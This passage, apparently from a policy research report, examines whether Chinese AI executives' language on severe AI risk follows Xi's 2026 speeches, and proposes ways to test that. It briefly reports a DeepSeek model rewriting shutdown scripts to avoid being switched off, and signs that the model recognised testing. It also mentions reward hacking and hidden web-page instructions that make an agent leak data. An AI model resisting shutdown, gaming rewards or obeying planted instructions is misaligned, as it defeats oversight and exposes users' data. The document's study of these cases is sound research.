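The next step was the set of safety commitments that 17 Chinese companies signed on 24 December 2024. They signed five months after the plenum and three months after the Framework, an order that fits well with companies following official signals. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment saw "a surprising consensus" on safeguards among leading developers in China and America. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) quotes him but argues that the Party's political goals for AI seriously constrain what individual Chinese companies and scientists can do.

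The commitments are weak evidence about executives' language because companies signed them through a government-backed organiser, the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA). Four central government departments oversee the alliance, and it works closely with CAICT. It had already set up a committee on safety and security governance in September 2023, and its policy and law group met to discuss the risks of AGI in January 2024, the month of Tencent's report. A company that signed was responding to the alliance, so its signature can't show that its founder had been listening to Xi or would have used the same words unprompted.

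Like the scientists' statements, 17 signatures on one text are a single event. To learn more from them, a researcher would need the list of companies that the alliance invited. If it invited only those 17, the signatures are better evidence about the invitation than about the companies. If it invited 60, the 43 that declined would form a comparison group.

CAICT described loss of control as less urgent than the leadership later did. In late 2025 it published a report, summarised in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*, that acknowledged such risks from AGI but ranked them as a medium-to-low priority for governance because they were unlikely in the near term. A few weeks later CAICT's head, Yu Xiaohui, lectured at the Politburo study session where Xi called for early action against loss of control of technology. Executives who said nothing about runaway AI that winter may not have followed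 Xi, but their silence was consistent with the position of CAICT, the institute that dealt with their companies' commitments. Before scoring silence as a failure to follow official signals, researchers should decide which official body the executive was likely to hear from.

### What companies did after Xi's July speech

Concordia AI's newsletter and press reports from August to early December 2026 describe safety measures at five of the ten firms in the proposed corpus: Zhipu, ByteDance, Moonshot, DeepSeek and MiniMax.

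Zhipu acted first, and by 17 August, a month after the Shanghai speech, it had delayed publishing the weights of its GLM-5.3 model, the files that let outsiders run and modify it. A researcher at Concordia AI said that, to the best of their knowledge, this was the first time a Chinese lab had publicly given safety as a reason for such a delay. *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) reports the remark and lists other measures, including systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work. Concordia AI's list of newsletter issues for the autumn also includes a new safety department at ByteDance and DeepSeek's efforts against reward hacking, in which an AI agent scores well without doing the task properly.

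On 24 October Moonshot introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro, having removed data related to cyberattacks from the model's training. The company said it aimed "not to release open weights that would extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026) reports that a week earlier China had proposed banning exports of AI technology for generating malware and restricting tools that find software flaws. Moonshot publishes its weights for users worldwide, so the draft export rules gave it a more direct reason to act than a speech three months earlier had.

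Around the beginning of December, DeepSeek published a policy on systemic risk, with stricter safety requirements for releasing its most advanced models. MiniMax restricted some capabilities in the public version of its new M4 model and offered them separately to a limited set of Chinese research institutions, after finding that M4 could break published encryption schemes and attack the company's own infrastructure. Both cases come from *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (Ma, 2026), an article in the state-run *Global Times* that presents them as a sign of Chinese companies' responsibility. The facts about the models are probably accurate, but in 2026 a state newspaper had a reason to look for such cases that it may not have had before.

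There is no baseline for judging whether action at five firms in under five months is a strong response, and some of the improvement had started earlier. On 29 May, seven weeks before the Shanghai speech, Concordia AI headlined its quarterly test results "Misuse Safeguards Improve while Loss-of-control Safety Stagnates". Xi's new phrase was about loss of control, but what Zhipu, Moonshot and MiniMax did afterwards mostly concerned hacking, which is misuse, and so continued the earlier trend.

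Executives may also have been responding to the growing risks of the models themselves. In August, Concordia AI reported that its risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. MiniMax gave this kind of reason when it described what M4 could do. A company whose model has just broken into the company's own servers has reason to be careful even without a speech urging caution.

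Executives had also heard official warnings about AI agents well before July. In mid-March, China's cybersecurity emergency team warned that attackers could hide instructions in web pages to make OpenClaw, a popular agent program, leak data. A week later, the Ministry of State Security issued guidance titled "Safe Lobster Farming Manual". According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*, the phrase then passed a million views on the social platform Xiaohongshu. An executive who talked about unsafe agents that spring could therefore have picked up the subject from social media.

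These cases consist of company actions and announcements written by unnamed staff. None includes a statement on severe risk by a named executive. Conversation at the July conference may have moved in a similar direction. Tse told Sixth Tone that he had seen more discussion of cybersecurity in China, but the same article described many companies as more concerned with making AI cheaper to run. Both accounts are attendees' impressions rather than counts.

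### Concordia AI's income and advisory role

Concordia AI advises some of the people it writes about. In the May 2024 edition of its report, it disclosed consulting fees from companies in mainland China, Hong Kong and Singapore. It said that none of this work was connected with the report and that no government or political group funded it. Concordia AI also advised on policy and served as deputy chief expert of the AIIA's safety governance committee, months before the alliance's members signed the December commitments.

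By November 2026, one of the clients was known to be DeepSeek, which paid for Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026). The assessment tested the model for cyberattack assistance, biological and chemical risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The two companies agreed the fee in advance, and DeepSeek had no right to review, revise or veto the findings. Without added safeguards, the model rewrote shutdown scripts in 40 per cent of relevant cases to avoid being switched off; with safeguards, it did so in 12 per cent. Concordia AI advised caution about that result because the model often showed signs of recognising that it was being tested.

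For a study of language, the assessment is useful mainly because it shows that DeepSeek commissioned work on loss of control at all. The commission is a poor substitute for the missing statements of DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, because a customer, a regulator or staff preparing the December policy could have prompted it.

The fees give Concordia AI a reason to judge companies leniently, but its published judgements are often critical. The May 2024 edition called internal ethics work at companies "largely a black box" and described Ant Group's claim about its ethics staff as difficult to verify. Concordia AI's choice of what to include may be biased in a subtler way. An organisation that wants Chinese companies to take safety seriously will notice when one does, and may have no reason to mention the others that released models as usual that month.

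Concordia AI's advisory role matters more for the question of who followed whom. It talks to companies, sits on an expert committee in a state-backed alliance, advises on policy and hosts a forum at WAIC each summer. If an executive and an official document start using the same unusual phrase around the same time, both may have taken it from a briefing by Concordia AI or another adviser. The executive's language would then match the official signal without having followed it. Researchers who find a match should check whether the phrase appears in the advisers' earlier publications.

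### Other compilations

The other collections differ in purpose, and none was designed to follow executives over time. The closest is *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024), for which Akash Wasil and Tim Durgin gathered public statements by prominent technical and policy figures in the two countries. They found that experts in both had expressed concern about AGI, an intelligence explosion and AI escaping human control. This shows that such concern existed in China by mid-2024, but not how common it was, because Wasil and Durgin were looking for views on these subjects.

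| Tracker | Purpose | How items were chosen | Coverage of executives |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The State of AI Safety in China* | Describe AI safety in China | Papers by a stated rule; statements by judgement | Some, when notable |
| Wasil and Durgin | Compare Chinese and American views of extreme risk | Public statements by prominent figures | Not studied as a group |
| MIRI's memo | Show Chinese willingness to cooperate | Statements that indicate it | No serving executive |
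| Carnegie Endowment | Explain China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes | One organisation | Not the subject |
| Sheehan and Singer | Explain how advisers see AI risks | One official framework | Not the subject |
| SemiAnalysis | Measure disclosure of safety tests | 857 releases by nine companies | None; companies only |

MIRI's memo has the narrowest selection. It would have excluded a speech by an official who dismissed the risks of AI, so a count of its entries by year would show rising concern even if dismissive speeches had increased just as fast.

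The Carnegie studies are more useful for understanding the official side. In June 2025 the Carnegie Endowment examined the China AI Safety and Development Association, founded that February, because the public knew little about it. According to the study, after DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, China put more emphasis on AI as a source of growth while also beginning to talk more concretely about catastrophic risks. In October, Sheehan and Singer interpreted version 2.0 of the Framework as a statement of how technical experts and policy advisers understood the risks. Showing that company executives agreed with the document would require separate evidence.

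### What researchers could recode

Concordia AI keeps a running list of China's domestic and international AI governance documents. A research team could use it as the calendar of official signals, which would save months of work. Because Concordia AI didn't compile the list to explain executives' behaviour, using it would also reduce the temptation to pick convenient dates. The team should save a copy before opening the corpus, since an editor may add a document that was obscure in 2024 after it becomes famous in 2026.

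The list gives dates, but the team would still have to rate each signal's strength itself. After the Politburo's April 2025 study session, Concordia AI wrote that the main themes were not new but that the session sent "a strong signal" of the leadership's closer attention to both AI development and safety. Other specialists thought less had changed. Using one organisation's rating would mean accepting its view of what the leadership meant.

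The database of safety papers could show whether company researchers changed what they studied. A coder would keep the papers with a senior author from one of the ten firms, mark those on loss of control or power-seeking, and compare the monthly share of marked papers with the same share for foreign companies. ByteDance's papers would need careful handling. Its Responsible AI team is among the 11 groups in the May 2024 edition, but the relevant safety work was done at ByteDance Research by researchers based in the United States, who may have had little reason to follow speeches in Beijing. The comparison would measure research priorities, which can change even if chief executives' public statements don't.

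Unlike the collections of statements, SemiAnalysis's list of releases provides a denominator of 857 models. Sorting them by release date would give the share with safety results before and after each signal, but only 31 models over almost six years have such results, which is too few for most comparisons. Only nine results were published at or before launch, so a change of habit at even one company could look like a national trend. The list also ends on 15 September 2026, only 60 days after the Shanghai speech.

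The newsletters are most useful as an index. A research assistant could note each executive, company and event in every issue, then find the full Chinese speech or interview behind each mention. Counting the mentions would not work, because the issues cover unequal periods. Issue 19, for example, covers January to March 2025 and is much longer than usual, which Concordia AI attributed partly to its staff's work at the Paris summit. A count per issue would show a surge of activity just before the April study session, partly because the newsletter was late.

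## What a match in language can and cannot prove

Suppose a research team runs the timing test on Xi's speeches of July 2026. It finds that the share of statements warning of severe risk rose 12 percentage points more among Chinese executives than among foreign executives (an invented figure), and that the gap wasn't growing before the speeches. The team would know that the Chinese executives' language changed after the speeches, but not why, because at least six explanations predict the same rise.

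| Explanation | What else researchers should find | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Permission: executives felt freer to voice existing worries | Signs of the same worry in earlier papers, posts or private talk; warnings in the speaker's own words | No earlier trace; only official phrases |
| Loyalty: they repeated phrases to please the leadership or win favour | Exact official wording, soon after the signal, mostly in front of officials | Warnings that go against official policy or cost the firm money |
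| Legal duty: a new rule required the language | A change when the rule takes effect, mainly in the documents it covers | The same rise in live interviews, where no rule applies |
| Shared cause: leaders and executives reacted to the same technical advance | A similar rise abroad; references to particular models or incidents | Phrases found only in the official text |
| Shared source: experts or firms had shaped the official wording | The phrase in expert papers or policy drafts before the signal | No earlier use, despite a thorough search |
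| Selection: organisers and editors changed who was heard | A rise on conference stages and in the press, but not on earnings calls | The same rise among the same people at fixed occasions |

Under the permission and loyalty explanations, Xi's speeches caused the change in executives' language. An executive who had worried for years and now felt safe to say so would be following the signal, as would one who did not care about the danger but wanted a subsidy. The claim under test could therefore be true even if no executive believed the warnings. Under the other four explanations, much of the rise might have happened without Xi's speeches.

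### Permission or loyalty

An earlier record of concern would suggest that official signals gave an executive permission to voice a view he already held, and it is the easiest such evidence to check. Zhang Peng of Zhipu signed the scientists' red lines in March 2024, so a warning from him in August 2026 would fit a view he had already endorsed. For most of the other executives, researchers would have to search technical papers and old Chinese posts for such a record.

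Extra detail is a less reliable sign of conviction. After the Third Plenum called for an oversight system for AI safety in July 2024, a senior official in Jiangsu province wrote about that goal in the *People's Daily*. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) report in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* that the official called for research on "frontier safety technology" and on keeping large general-purpose models controllable, neither of which the plenum's decision had mentioned. Someone loyally elaborating a central text can be more specific than the text, so a coder shouldn't assume that an executive who adds detail is speaking from conviction.

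It may help more to check which part of a signal people repeat. The April 2025 study session was mostly about capability, and Lingua Sinica highlighted its call for a "self-controlled" system of AI software and hardware, meaning one independent of foreign suppliers. An executive who only wanted to please could have praised that goal and left out risk, much as Zhejiang's Party secretary did. If executives instead repeated the paragraph on safety, permission would explain their language better than a wish to please. This check is weaker for the Shanghai speech because risk was the second of its four points, so a loyal speaker had good reason to mention it.

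If executives echo the leadership to win favour, those with the most to gain should do so most. Afra Wang's *Mandate of AI*, an account of visits to Chinese AI companies in spring 2026, identifies a state semiconductor fund as the lead investor in DeepSeek. It was the fund's first investment in a large-model company. DeepSeek's public language should then have moved closer to official wording after the investment, and the shift should be larger than at companies that raise money from private shareholders. DeepSeek's chief executive hardly speaks in public, so the comparison would have to rely on company documents. The earlier finding that firms with larger subsidies didn't use more nationalist language is a slight reason to doubt that the effect would be large.

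### New rules and new models

On 2 April 2026, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and nine other bodies issued measures on the ethics review of AI projects. The measures require companies, universities and research institutes to set up AI ethics committees, according to Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026). An executive who described such a committee at WAIC in July may have been reporting what the law had required since April.

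The measures apply to every Chinese developer, so none can serve as a comparison. Researchers can compare kinds of text instead. A duty to set up a committee should affect annual reports and policy documents, but it doesn't oblige a founder to bring up runaway AI in a live interview. If language about risk increases only in formal documents, the law is the more likely cause. It is harder to separate the effect of the Shanghai speech from that of the rules on human-like AI services, which took effect two days before it, on 15 July 2026. The authorities had issued the rules in April, so an increase that began in the spring could reflect the rules but not the speech. If the increase began in mid-July, the timing wouldn't distinguish between them, and coders would have to rely on whether executives mention what the rules require.

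A shared technical cause is harder to rule out because leaders and executives watch the same models. The agent program OpenClaw, for example, came out before the official warnings. By July, both groups had more to react to. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, a collection of essays for the Asia Society (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), describes a conference where American debates over how to restrict powerful models recurred in public panels and private meetings.

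Comparing when each company's warnings began could help to separate the two causes. If a company's own model alarms its executives, its warnings should begin soon after that model shows a dangerous ability, so the dates should differ between companies. If Xi's speech prompted the warnings, they should begin at about the same time. After July, companies took safety measures at different times. Zhipu had acted by mid-August, Moonshot by late October and MiniMax around the start of December. Those gaps fit the first explanation better, although a company can only delay or restrict a model when it has one ready to release, so the speech could also have led to staggered measures.

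### Zheng Nanning and the shared source

Politburo study sessions last about two hours, and a lecture by an outside expert usually takes up most of the time, according to ChinaTalk. Zheng Nanning of Xi'an Jiaotong University gave the April 2025 lecture. He also "put forth suggestions for work", according to the official summary, as translated by CSET (2025), Georgetown University's technology policy centre. Neither his lecture nor his suggestions are in the public record. DigiChina notes that the fullest account of the session is Xinhua's report.

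Zheng's WAIC warning about AI that trains itself came three months later. According to Concordia AI, safety took up one slide of a talk about systems that understand goals and make their own plans. Zheng also said that deploying AI faster might give a company or country a temporary advantage but would probably weaken human oversight.

Zheng may have told the Politburo the same thing in April, in which case Xi's phrase about "unprecedented" risks was partly a response to him. An executive who warned of self-improving AI in August 2025 could have been quoting Zheng, but a timing test built around the April session would count the warning as evidence of Xi's influence.

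Yu Xiaohui, by contrast, warned publicly about AI and weapons of mass destruction in July 2025, six months before he lectured the Politburo. He too "offered work recommendations" at his lecture, according to the summary translated in CSIS's *At the 24th collective study session of the CCP Politburo* (2026). His warning can't have come from that session, but it could have come from the earlier one in April.

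Some ideas can be traced further back. Zhou Bowen, who directs the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory, proposed a "45-degree law" in 2024, under which safety and capability should advance at the same rate. The Logogram newsletter's essay *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* notes that METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI models, had recently published a similar graph. At WAIC in 2025, an official from a research centre under China's economic planning agency presented the law as a leading Chinese example of safety thinking. An executive who cited the law the following month may not have learned it from the official, or even from a Chinese source.

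Singer and colleagues, drawing on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese media reports and Party documents, give the fullest evidence that experts raised these ideas before officials did. In May 2023, five months before Xi launched his governance initiative, prominent Chinese academics and industry figures signed an international statement that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. By July 2024, Xue Lan of Tsinghua had led the drafting of a paper that called AI safety a global public good. The Venice statement used the idea two months after that July, and Xi applied similar words to AI itself seven months later.

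Singer and colleagues think that this circle of experts may be influencing the leadership, but don't claim to have shown it. They also suspect that the government backed the experts' new safety association mainly to gain a place in international discussions. If so, Xi could have picked up the experts' vocabulary without sharing their level of concern.

A study of executives can check whether those close to the experts used a phrase before the official signal and the others only after it. Tsinghua is the centre of the association, and Tang Jie is both a Tsinghua professor and Zhipu's chief scientist. Expert influence is therefore most plausible at Zhipu. All three core-group warnings in the earlier sample also came from Zhipu, so they are poor evidence that executives in general take their language from the Party.

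Expert discussion can also continue when the leadership isn't emphasising the subject. Concordia AI found that the official summaries of the main sessions at the November 2025 World Internet Conference barely mentioned AI and didn't address its safety. Experts at the conference still discussed the most severe risks.

### Who gets on stage and into print

After Xi spoke in Shanghai, a state newspaper reported that his remarks had "received positive responses from domestic and foreign enterprises and experts" (Global Times' *China sends fresh signal on global AI cooperation at WAIC* (2026)). An editor looking for such responses will find them, so a researcher who collected executives' statements from the following week's press coverage would find close agreement with Xi, even if most executives had said nothing or had talked about chips.

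Organisers have a similar influence. In 2025, they devoted one of WAIC's main sessions to safety for the first time. An executive who had been making the same remarks in a side room could now make them to a much larger audience, and more reporters would record them.

Censors also affect which texts are available to study. *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate* (Yaqiu Wang, 2026) reports that they have removed articles urging the government to allow foreign AI tools and others warning of falling quality in creative work. If censors deleted warnings that clashed with official language and left those that matched it, the surviving texts would look more aligned with that language than the full set did before deletion.

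Earnings calls are the best check on selection because the company chooses the speakers, the dates follow a fixed timetable and full recordings often exist. A rise at WAIC and in newspapers but not on the calls of Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu would probably reflect the choices of organisers and editors. But investors may not ask about runaway AI, so the lack of a rise on earnings calls wouldn't be enough to prove that selection explains the difference.

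### Marquis and Qian on symbol and substance

Management scholars Marquis and Qian studied a similar problem in *Corporate Social Responsibility Reporting in China* (2014), examining how and why Chinese firms respond to government signals about proper corporate conduct. They used the social responsibility reports in which companies describe what they do for workers, communities and the environment. Their data covered roughly 1,600 listed firms and all the reports those firms issued from 2006 to 2009.

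They first asked which firms published a report at all. Their model linked that decision to the ways a firm depended on the government. It included whether the firm was private or state-owned, whether its executives sat on political councils, its political history and its financial resources.

Marquis and Qian then examined how far the reports matched what companies did. A report is symbolic if it is detached from the firm's conduct and substantive if it reflects real activity. They expected reports to be more substantive where officials were more likely to check. They judged that likelihood partly by a firm's ties to the bureaucracy and how developed government institutions were in its region.

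The results generally supported the predictions. Political dependence helped explain which firms issued reports, and firms were more likely to back their reports with action where the government was likely to monitor them. A company might therefore publish a report because it needs the government's goodwill, and act on it because the government may check. The evidence is observational, so firms in regions with stronger institutions may have followed through more often for other reasons, such as better management.

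The same distinction can be applied to AI companies.

| Conduct | Symbolic | Substantive |
|---|---|---|
| Safety tests | A promise to test, or a general description of testing | Results for a named model, with methods, published before or at release |
| Staff | A new committee or department | Published headcount and budget, and the power to stop a release |
| Release decisions | A statement that safety comes first | A delay or restriction that costs the company users or revenue |

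Much of the available material on tests is symbolic. The website for the December 2024 safety commitments lists 43 practices that companies follow, but Concordia AI found the descriptions too generic to show what any one company does. According to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, DeepSeek was missing from the second round of commitments in 2025. By then, none of the Chinese signatories of the separate Seoul commitments had fulfilled them, and compliance elsewhere was also patchy.

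Staffing and budgets can distinguish between leaders who use the same language about AI risk. Huang Tiejun, who chairs the Beijing Academy of AI, has called for as much investment in dealing with AI's risks as in developing it. Zhou Bowen, who runs a laboratory in Shanghai, makes much the same argument. The Logogram essay finds that Huang's academy has not been a major producer of safety research, while Zhou's laboratory supports one of the largest safety research groups in China. A count of their speeches would rate the two men about the same. Both run state-backed institutes, but the same comparison would work for companies that published their safety budgets.

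Release decisions are the most persuasive evidence because they can be expensive. Zhipu's delay in publishing GLM-5.3 and Moonshot's removal of cyberattack data both made a product less useful to some customers. Neither decision proves that the company was responding to Xi, but an executive's talk of danger is harder to dismiss as flattery when the company also gives something up.

If the finding about monitoring carries over to AI, conduct should improve most where outsiders can measure it. CAICT, the government research institute, released a new version of its safety benchmark in February 2026 and, as Concordia AI reports, extended it to the most severe risks. Researchers could check whether companies improved more on the hazards the new benchmark tests than on those it leaves out. Greater improvement on the tested hazards would be evidence that monitoring had an effect, and a speech by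 Xi would be at most an indirect cause.

A study should compare Chinese companies with foreign ones on conduct as well as language. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave failing grades to DeepSeek, to Elon Musk's xAI in the United States and to Mistral in France. Weak safety practice at a Chinese company is therefore poor evidence that its executives are less sincere than foreign executives, or that politics explains the gap between what they say and what the company does.

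### Are the speakers candid?

Public statements reveal more about a speaker's beliefs if the speaker was free to say something else. The Logogram essay argues that Chinese experts often have that freedom. Careful people avoid contradicting the Party's line, and some act as mouthpieces, but where the leadership hasn't settled on a position, intellectuals have "considerable leeway" in their own fields.

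The author reviews three scientists whose records on AI risk go back well before the official signals on loss of control. Huang wrote in 2015 about a machine "superbrain" that might surpass people, and in 2021 he and six colleagues published a paper on countermeasures against the dangers of artificial general intelligence. Zhang Bo, a founder of the field in China, told an audience at Wuzhen in 2022 that people had already lost control of neural networks while the machines were still rudimentary. Most of the sources are in Chinese and many are speeches to Chinese audiences, so the scientists were probably not performing for foreigners.

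The author acknowledges most of the argument's limits. Some experts may talk about safety to join a global class of far-sighted technologists. Zhang is also chief scientist of RealAI, which sells AI security products, so he has a commercial reason to stress the danger. The three men were among the most vocal scientists in China, so their frankness can't show how many others kept quiet.

Yaqiu Wang, a human rights researcher, attributes the quiet of China's AI debate to "control, not consent". She cites Jack Ma, who disappeared from public view after criticising financial regulators, and executives of the AI company Manus, whom the authorities barred from leaving the country in 2026 while investigating its sale to Meta. In her account, founders have learned from such cases to leave the largest questions about AI to the state. She accepts that people can still complain in public about job losses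 and scams, especially if they present them as problems of responsible governance.

Her examples are strong evidence that Chinese executives have reason to be careful, but weaker evidence about loss of control, because none involves anyone punished for warning that AI might escape human control. Executives who give that warning aren't criticising a regulator, and official documents have described the same danger since 2024. Fear would better explain silence about surveillance, or about whether the country should slow down. Her essay, published on 25 June 2026, also predates Xi's Shanghai speech by three weeks.

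Alvin Wang Graylin, a contributor to the Asia Society's collection, gives a less dramatic reason for the quiet. After talking to people at the 2026 conference, he concluded that Chinese labs generally treat safety as a matter of complying with government rules, which they already find burdensome, and that loss of control is largely absent from their priorities. In the same collection, Paul Triolo sees a "major evolution" in Chinese thinking about AI safety since 2025 and calls Xi's remarks groundbreaking.

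The two accounts mostly concern different people. Triolo's evidence comes from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, Tsinghua and other institutes that evaluate models or write standards, and Graylin also notes growing attention to loss of control at some safety institutions. Graylin's account is more relevant to a study of executives, though it relies on unnamed contacts he met around a single conference. If he is right, loyalty would explain a sudden rise in executives' warnings after July 2026 better than long-held fears would.

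Logogram's argument about leeway applies only partly to executives. A professor's job is to comment on the field, while a chief executive has to consider investors, regulators and a product to sell. The argument fits Tang Jie best because he holds both kinds of post. If people have the most freedom while policy is unsettled, an executive's warning from March 2024 is better evidence of belief than the same words in August 2026, after Xi had made them safe and perhaps useful to say. This is a problem for the timing test, which relies most on statements from the period when they are the weakest evidence of what the speaker thinks.

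### Why silence is ambiguous

When Afra Wang's group asked researchers at Chinese labs about the future, the researchers kept giving the same modest answer, that they wanted AI to replace them. She calls this "the wisdom of what not to say". It was a safe answer to give foreigners who might publish anything they heard. She also describes an unwritten social contract that leaves questions about jobs, inequality and human meaning to the state and the academics it supports. Nathan Lambert, an American AI researcher on the trip, thought instead that fewer Chinese researchers had developed opinions on such subjects or wanted to.

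An executive who says nothing about AI risk may be unworried, have no opinion, be afraid to speak, or think the subject is somebody else's job. The reason affects how the executive is likely to react to an official signal. One who is afraid should speak more freely after Xi has raised the danger himself. One who considers AI risk the state's business may take Xi's speech as proof that the state is dealing with it, and stay quiet. In that case, finding no increase in the executive's statements about AI risk after the speech wouldn't show that the executive had ignored Xi.

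Confidential questions can bring out views that people don't express in public. *Survey: How Do Elite Chinese Students Feel About the Risks of AI?* (2024) found that the students were most concerned about the use of AI for surveillance, followed by misinformation and then existential risk. Surveillance is dangerous to discuss in public. Yaqiu Wang says the authorities deleted posts by Lao Dongyan, a Tsinghua law professor who had warned about it, and suspended her account. Yet Nick Corvino, who worked on the survey, noticed that none of the students he dealt with seemed worried about answering.

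Executives would be harder to survey, since even an anonymous answer from a founder of one of ten companies may be easy to trace. A list experiment could protect a larger group, such as their senior staff. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 200 managers see four harmless statements and another 200 see the same four plus "I worry that AI will escape human control". Managers report only how many statements they agree with. If the averages are 2.0 and 2.3, about 30 per cent of managers have this worry, and nobody knows which ones. The estimate is imprecise, since the 95 per cent interval runs from roughly 10 to 50 per cent if the answers have a standard deviation of about 1.

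### Evidence that could decide between the explanations

The most direct evidence about a speech would be its drafts. If a sentence on loss of control was already in a founder's text on 5 July 2026, it didn't come from Xi's speeches that month. If a policy officer added it on 14 July, the day after Xinhua announced that Xi would attend, the signal looks like the cause. Interviewers could ask speechwriters when such a sentence was added and who suggested it. Speechwriters may answer this more readily than a question about whether their employer means what he says.

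Private remarks need almost as careful a reading as public ones. Lab leaders told Graylin that the government wasn't pressing them to stop publishing their models' weights. In the same month, Reuters and the Financial Times reported that officials had met major technology firms to discuss limiting foreign access to the most capable models. Graylin suggests that the labs may not have known about the discussions, that the government may have been divided, or that the planned limits may have been narrower than they sounded. The leaders may also have been guarded because they were speaking to a foreign visitor.

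A remark deserves more trust when it could hurt the person making it. One founder told Afra Wang that companies had to buy Huawei chips, but that his own company didn't use them. He had little to gain by admitting this to a writer. His remark is also a small example of symbolic compliance, in which a company satisfies an official demand on paper and carries on as before. Several of Graylin's contacts argued that American chip controls make Chinese AI less safe because labs short of computing power test less thoroughly. That may be true, but their remarks deserve less trust because they want the chips.

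Zhang Peng's signature on the October 2025 call to ban the development of superintelligence is the clearest public case in the executives' record of a position that loyalty to official policy explains poorly. No official signal had asked for a ban, and Zhipu's business is building ever more capable models. But Zhang risked little by signing, because the letter bound nobody and he had just told reporters that full superintelligence was unlikely by 2030. Warnings about a company's own model are also less damaging to the company than they look. When MiniMax disclosed that M4 could attack the company's own systems, it admitted a danger but also advertised the model's ability.

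A reversal of official tone would reveal the most about why executives use this language. Suppose the leadership stopped mentioning loss of control and began to dismiss such fears as a foreign plot to hold China back. Executives who had repeated the phrase out of loyalty should drop it within weeks. Those who had used Xi's words as cover for a real worry might go quiet in public but keep their safety teams and continue to publish technical work. Language that a rule requires should last as long as the rule. If executives were responding to the models themselves, their warnings should continue to follow new models and incidents.

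China has partly reversed its AI policy once. Regulators published a strict draft of their rules on generative AI in 2023, then issued a milder version that July, which gave equal weight to development and safety. Singer and colleagues link the change to the leadership's wish to revive growth after the pandemic lockdowns. The episode allows few comparisons between executives, because the rules mostly concerned political content and several of the younger companies barely existed. But researchers can still check whether the leaders of Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu talked less about the dangers of AI in the second half of 2023, while news from abroad gave them more reason to.
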